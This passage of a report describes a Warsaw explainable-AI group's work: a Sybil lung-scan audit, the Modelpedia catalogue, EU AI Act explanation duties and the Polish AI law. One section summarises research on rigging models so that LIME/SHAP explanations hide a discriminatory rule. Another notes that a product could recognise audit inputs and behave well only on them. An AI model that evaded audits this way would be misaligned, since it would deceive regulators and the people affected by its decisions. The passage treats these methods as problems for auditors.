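The team also inserted each of 20 nodules at about 900 points in each of 12 patients' scans, which gave roughly 200,000 altered scans. Malignant nodules had less effect on the score near the outer edge of the lung. This is a weakness because adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, usually develops there. Distance from the edge alone explained only 7% of the variation, but about 46% when the analysis accounted for differences between nodules. The team suspects that the edge effect occurs because the network pads the borders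 of an image with zeros.

Sobieski and colleagues conclude that errors like the electrode one make deployment unacceptable. Their examples show that such errors occur, but a hospital would also need to know how often these errors change a decision and whether its patients would be better off with Sybil.

The paper suggests that auditors could apply S(H)NAP to commercial products because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs. The work on nodules needed only these, but the team found the electrodes using Sybil's internal attention maps, which mark the areas the network weights most heavily. An auditor without access to a product's internals would need another way to choose which areas to test.

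The authors came from the CCAI, the two Warsaw universities, the Medical University of Warsaw, the Jagiellonian University, Google, Massachusetts General Hospital, Harvard Medical School and an American medical computing centre. NCN and FNP funded the project, and ICML accepted the paper in 2026. Fraunhofer HHI took no part, so the audit resulted from the grant but not from the strategic partnership. Sybil's developers have no known response.

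### Results of the Berlin partnership

Biecek and Samek have written at least three papers together since the centre opened. *Model Science* came first, and *The case for model science*, written with four other authors, followed in 2026. The third, *Modelpedia* (2026), is by Franciszek Bernat, Dawid Płudowski, Michał Włodarczyk and six colleagues, including Biecek and Samek. It is the only one of the three known to have been funded by FNP's grant.

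Modelpedia is a searchable catalogue of research findings about particular AI models. Such findings are scattered through thousands of papers, and people often forget them when a newer model appears. The team selected roughly the most relevant 15% of papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A language model then extracted 1,026 findings and linked each one to the model, dataset and method concerned, with supporting quotations from the paper.

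Most of the findings rest on correlations, and only a minority of researchers changed something inside a model to see what happened. This supports the case for experiments like the Sybil audit, though the evidence comes mostly from one conference in one year. A second language model checked the catalogue's entries and confirmed every finding, but disagreed with about 20% of the entries on the main measurement. The catalogue's accuracy is harder to judge because this checker may have been too lenient, and a sample checked by people would be better evidence. The authors also say they do not assess whether the original papers were right.

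Samek is the only author from Fraunhofer HHI on both *Model Science* and *Modelpedia*. The collaboration has lasted since at least 2022, but in their publications it looks more like a partnership between two professors than between two institutions. It began well before the FNP grant, so the grant cannot be the reason for it.

Samek also spoke at the inauguration, and the centre held a workshop from 7 to 10 October 2025, mainly to strengthen cooperation with his institute, according to Warsaw University of Technology's *Official inauguration of the WUT Centre for Credible Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The subjects included red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the control of models that combine text and images. The organisers also invited researchers from Poznań, Wrocław and Kraków. The university expected the workshop to lead to papers and projects, but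 no publication has been publicly linked to it. There is also no public record of longer staff exchanges or jointly supervised doctoral students.

### Pisa and Munich

The University of Pisa was a planned partner of the centre from the start. Its known contribution is to Modelpedia, through Riccardo Guidotti, who works on explanation methods.

The link with Munich came through Baniecki, who did a research stay at LMU Munich in March with Maximilian Muschalik, Fabian Fumagalli and Eyke Hüllermeier. He told TRR 318, a German research centre on explainability, that they worked on explaining models that combine images and language. The four later published a paper on the subject at NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, with Biecek and Barbara Hammer.

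Their method, FIXLIP, explains CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. FIXLIP measures how much particular words and parts of the image jointly contribute to that score, using a relative of Shapley values that averages over combinations of inputs instead of orders. In one example, the strongest link was between the word "doll" in the caption and a part of the image containing the printed word "dollar", apparently because CLIP had matched the spelling instead of the toy. According to the *Modelpedia* entry, this finding is limited because it comes from a single image and the researchers did not remove the printed word to see whether the score would fall.

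## The EU AI Act, Polish AI policy and public debate, 2021–2026

The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems, imposes legal duties related to some of the questions that MI².AI studies. It entered into force in August 2024, and its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists product safety laws, and an AI system in a product covered by those laws, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop systems, from deployers, who use them. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring model is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer.

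### The duties to explain

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The design must also let them guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

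A rejected loan applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 86, not from either of these articles. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies when the decision rests on the output of an Annex III system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

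Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, as the European Commission's *Article 86* explains. The main overlap is with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over decisions made solely by automated means. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR does not already entitle someone to an explanation. It may therefore apply mainly when a bank employee makes the final decision after looking at a model's score. The boundary between the two laws is still unsettled. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025), an article in a Polish law journal, examines how Article 86 applies to fully and partly automated decisions.

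### The 2026 delay

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force six days before that date. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) give late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons compliance had become harder than expected.

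The amendments changed the starting dates of Articles 13 and 14 but left the wording of both articles, and of Article 86, as it was. These are the current dates, based on the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

| Article | Who owes the duty, and to whom | Start for Annex III uses | Start for Annex I products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider to deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
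| 14 | Provider, for the people overseeing the system | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Deployer to the person affected | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply |

The right to an explanation under Article 86 already exists in law, but it may have little effect before December 2027, because legislators postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that uses an older credit model could argue that it owes its customers no explanation under the Act. A court might disagree, since the legislators postponed other articles but not Article 86.

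Much of the group's applied work is in medicine, where the Act applies differently. Software that analyses CT scans is usually a medical device, so Articles 13 and 14 will apply to it from August 2028 and patients will generally have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The European Commission has until August 2027 to decide where existing product laws protect people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14.

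### Whether a company's explanation can be trusted

None of the three articles prescribes a method. A bank could use a model simple enough to read directly, or keep a complex model and calculate an explanation afterwards with software such as DALEX.

There is a reasonable legal case for the second option. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of a decision, which a short list of the largest contributions might provide. Article 14 mentions the available interpretation tools and methods, so the legislators evidently expected people to use them. But the company that owes the explanation normally controls the model, the data and the software, and it may have reasons to hide how it really decides.

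Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 papers on how people can manipulate explanations and how others can stop them. The group's ARES grant paid for the work. Many of the attacks share a simple aim, which is to change the explanation while leaving the model's predictions almost the same:

f′(x) ≈ f(x), but g(f′, x) ≠ g(f, x)

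Here f is the original model, f′ is the rigged one, x is a real case such as a loan applicant, and g is the explanation.

One attack exploits the way tools such as LIME and SHAP test a model on altered records. These records describe artificial people, some of them implausible, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Suppose a bank rejects applicants from a certain district. It can train a detector to recognise artificial records, then build a system that applies the district rule to real applicants and a harmless rule based on income to artificial ones. The explanation software tests the system mostly on artificial records, so it reports that income matters most.

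Researchers have tested this on a model that predicted violent crime rates in American communities and relied on the share of white residents. After the attack, the explanation ranked an irrelevant input above race, though the model still used race in its predictions for real communities.

Other attacks leave the model unchanged and alter the data used to produce the explanation. Baniecki, Biecek and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted the risk of a heart attack. They made sex look either suspiciously important or harmless by altering three other inputs in the comparison data, without changing the data on sex. A subtler version uses only genuine records, selected to make the explanation look fair, and checking each record for forgery would not expose it.

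Even an accurate explanation can mislead. When two inputs are closely related, such as race and neighbourhood, someone can describe a model's behaviour quite faithfully using either. In a study of bail decisions, people trusted a model more when its explanation left out race and gender and mentioned inputs that seemed relevant to the case. This is a particular problem for Article 86, because a company could truthfully describe a decision's "main elements" and leave out the one the applicant would want to challenge.

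People are not very good at noticing manipulated explanations. In another study that Baniecki and Biecek review, 140 online participants gave 3,500 answers about whether a model had classified film reviews correctly, and manipulated explanations deceived many of the participants. Experiments also suggest that customers would need to send a company an impractically large number of queries to detect manipulation.

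Some of these methods have known defences. An auditor can average several kinds of explanation, which makes it harder to rig them all, or keep the artificial records realistic so that a detector cannot easily spot them. The auditor can also filter out abnormal records before calculating the explanation. When the survey appeared, though, nobody had clearly dealt with hidden triggers in a model or with altered comparison data, and researchers had not yet studied attackers who adapt to a known defence.

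The evidence that explanations can be manipulated comes from laboratory experiments, often on the same few datasets, and gives little indication of how often companies do it. Baniecki and Biecek proposed a catalogue of real cases in which explanations had caused harm. They used the term "XAI-washing" for when companies present inauthentic explanations to satisfy a legal requirement. They also asked how such manipulation fits the AI Act but left the question open.

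The problem also affects newer experimental audits, such as the Sybil audit, which depended on the model processing altered scans the same way as real ones. Sybil's developers had no known reason to cheat, but a company that expected such an audit could in principle train its product to recognise altered scans and behave well on them.

Explanations calculated afterwards may sometimes satisfy the Act. They can help an honest bank find mistakes and give a customer something specific to dispute. But they are poor evidence of compliance when the company under suspicion produced them and nobody else can examine the system. Requiring a simple model would help only in part, because a company could publish one model and use another.

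BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, a customer would need an outside body that can compare the explanation with the bank's actual decisions. The 2026 amendments make this possible in some cases by allowing the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, to demand access to the systems it supervises and appoint independent experts and auditors. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these systems include AI built into the largest online platforms and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities would normally supervise an ordinary bank's credit model.

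### DARLING

The group has also studied AI regulation. Its DARLING project (2022–2024) set out to trace how ideas about AI move between scientific papers, expert reports and legal texts. Computer scientists, political scientists and physicists planned to work on it together.

The plan in *Research grants* is to use language models to identify the issues in each document, such as a particular threat from AI or a proposed definition of it. It then uses network analysis to follow these issues from one document to another, and simulations to try to predict how they will spread. If a concern appeared in research papers in 2019, in expert reports in 2020 and in a draft law in 2021, the method should detect the sequence. The sequence alone would not prove that the researchers had influenced the legislators, since both might have reacted to the same scandal.

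The project also used Institutional Grammar, a way of breaking rules into standard parts. Applied to Article 86, it might produce the following:

| Part of the rule | Article 86 |
|---|---|
| Who | The deployer |
| Must, may or must not | Must |
| Does what | Explains the decision to the person affected |
| Under what conditions | The decision rests on a listed high-risk system and has significant effects |

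Splitting many drafts this way would let researchers see, for instance, when "may" became "must" or when legislators added a condition that narrowed a right.

The group's list gives no funder for DARLING, and no published results seem clearly linked to it. The project shows that the group was interested in policy and planned to study it. It would count as influence only if officials had used its tools or findings, and none are known to have done so.

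### The Polish AI law and the AI Commission

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to choose authorities to supervise AI systems. Poland missed the deadline by almost a year. Its AI law, dated 3 July 2026, created the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence (the AI Commission), whose chair is Pamela Krzypkowska.

The main provisions appear in the Sejm's *Ustawa z dnia 11 czerwca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the version the lower house of parliament sent to the Senate. The final law may differ in detail. Under the June text, the AI Commission supervises the market for AI systems, decides on breaches of the AI Act and acts as Poland's contact point for the EU. It has a chair, two deputy chairs and four other members. The consumer protection office, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the electronic communications office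 each choose one of the four.

No seat is reserved for a scientist, but the chair can invite specialists to meetings as unpaid advisers. This would be the most obvious way for someone like Biecek to contribute. The law exempts scientific research and development, except for tests under real-world conditions, so it does not cover most of the group's experiments.

Companies can ask the AI Commission how the rules apply to them. An application costs PLN 150 and must state the facts and the company's own legal view. The AI Commission has 30 days to reply, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the company's view as the official opinion. An opinion binds the AI Commission in that case. The AI Commission can later correct a mistake, but a company that followed the opinion in the meantime must not suffer for it.

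This procedure could produce some of the first Polish answers on what counts as an adequate explanation. A bank might ask whether a list of the five largest contributions to a credit score satisfies Article 86. But the AI Commission would rely on the bank's description, and the procedure does not require it to test the model. If the bank had rigged the explanation, the AI Commission would probably not detect it. Under the rule on missed deadlines, a busy office could also approve a weak method by failing to reply. However, the AI Commission must publish its opinions, with names and trade secrets removed, so outside researchers will be able to criticise them.

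Krzypkowska told a Warsaw conference in December 2026 that most Polish firms do not understand the rules on AI and that this is, in a sense, not their fault (Nauka w Polsce, *Szefowa Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI*, 2026). She sees explaining the rules as part of the AI Commission's job. She also said that businesses, scientists and civil society organisations need to work together on standards for responsible use, because the law does not always settle what people ought to do.

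The AI Commission has a role in policy as well as enforcement. It can propose legislation to the digital affairs minister, and ministers must send it draft government documents on AI for an opinion. These include the draft national AI policy to 2030, so the AI Commission should be able to give a non-binding opinion on any future version.

### Evidence of influence on the law

Biecek, MI².AI and the CCAI are not known to have taken a direct part in making the Polish AI law, whether through a comment in the public consultation, a seat on an advisory body or a commissioned expert opinion. This does not rule out informal advice, or a comment that one of the two universities submitted under its own name.

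Citations in official documents would be somewhat stronger evidence, because they would mean that officials had at least come across the group's work. The articles of a law do not normally cite research, so any citations would more likely appear in impact assessments or replies to consultation comments. No such citation is known either.

The strongest evidence of influence would be a change in a legal text traceable to the group. The EU had an opportunity to make such a change when it amended the AI Act in 2026, three years after Baniecki and Biecek had asked how manipulated explanations fit the Act. The amendments did not change the wording of the three articles on explanation and oversight, so they added no requirement there that explanations withstand manipulation. Legislators were mainly trying to reduce the burden on companies, and a stricter duty would have conflicted with that aim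 whatever the research showed.

BEUC says it successfully called for the right to an explanation that became Article 86. This is BEUC's own account, and other organisations may have asked for the same thing. Nobody seems to have made a similar claim for the Warsaw group, linking a specific demand to a specific article.

Legislation's influence on the group is easier to document than the group's influence on legislation. The plan for HOMER, a grant that began in 2020, justified the research partly by the GDPR's "right to explanation" and argued that existing methods were far from satisfying it. DARLING's first subject was EU regulation of AI. The group has drawn research questions and arguments for funding from legislation, which may also create customers for the auditing tools that the CCAI has promised.

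### Public debate and popular education

Biecek's work for a general audience is a more visible part of his public role. He has given interviews about responsibility for AI and about AI systems that persuade people. His popular work also includes comics, courses on data, and a poll about AI failures called Epic Fails. On a similar subject, he and Samek argue that researchers should put more effort into finding faults in models.

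In November 2026 he received the Maciej W. Grabski distinction from Fundacja na rzecz Nauki Polskiej (FNP) for this side of his work. The award is for scholars who take an active part in public debate, explain how scientific reasoning works and help people tell science from theories that do not meet scientific standards. It is worth PLN 20,000, according to FNP's call for nominations, *Wyróżnienia im. prof. Macieja W. Grabskiego*.

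The award is good evidence that a major scientific institution values his popular work. However, FNP also funds the CCAI, so it is not a complete outsider, and the award's stated purpose is unrelated to legislation. Popular education could still affect policy slowly, for example if a former student later drafts rules or a journalist learns to ask how a company tested its model. Such effects are very hard to trace, and neither the award nor the number of people who took a course can measure them.
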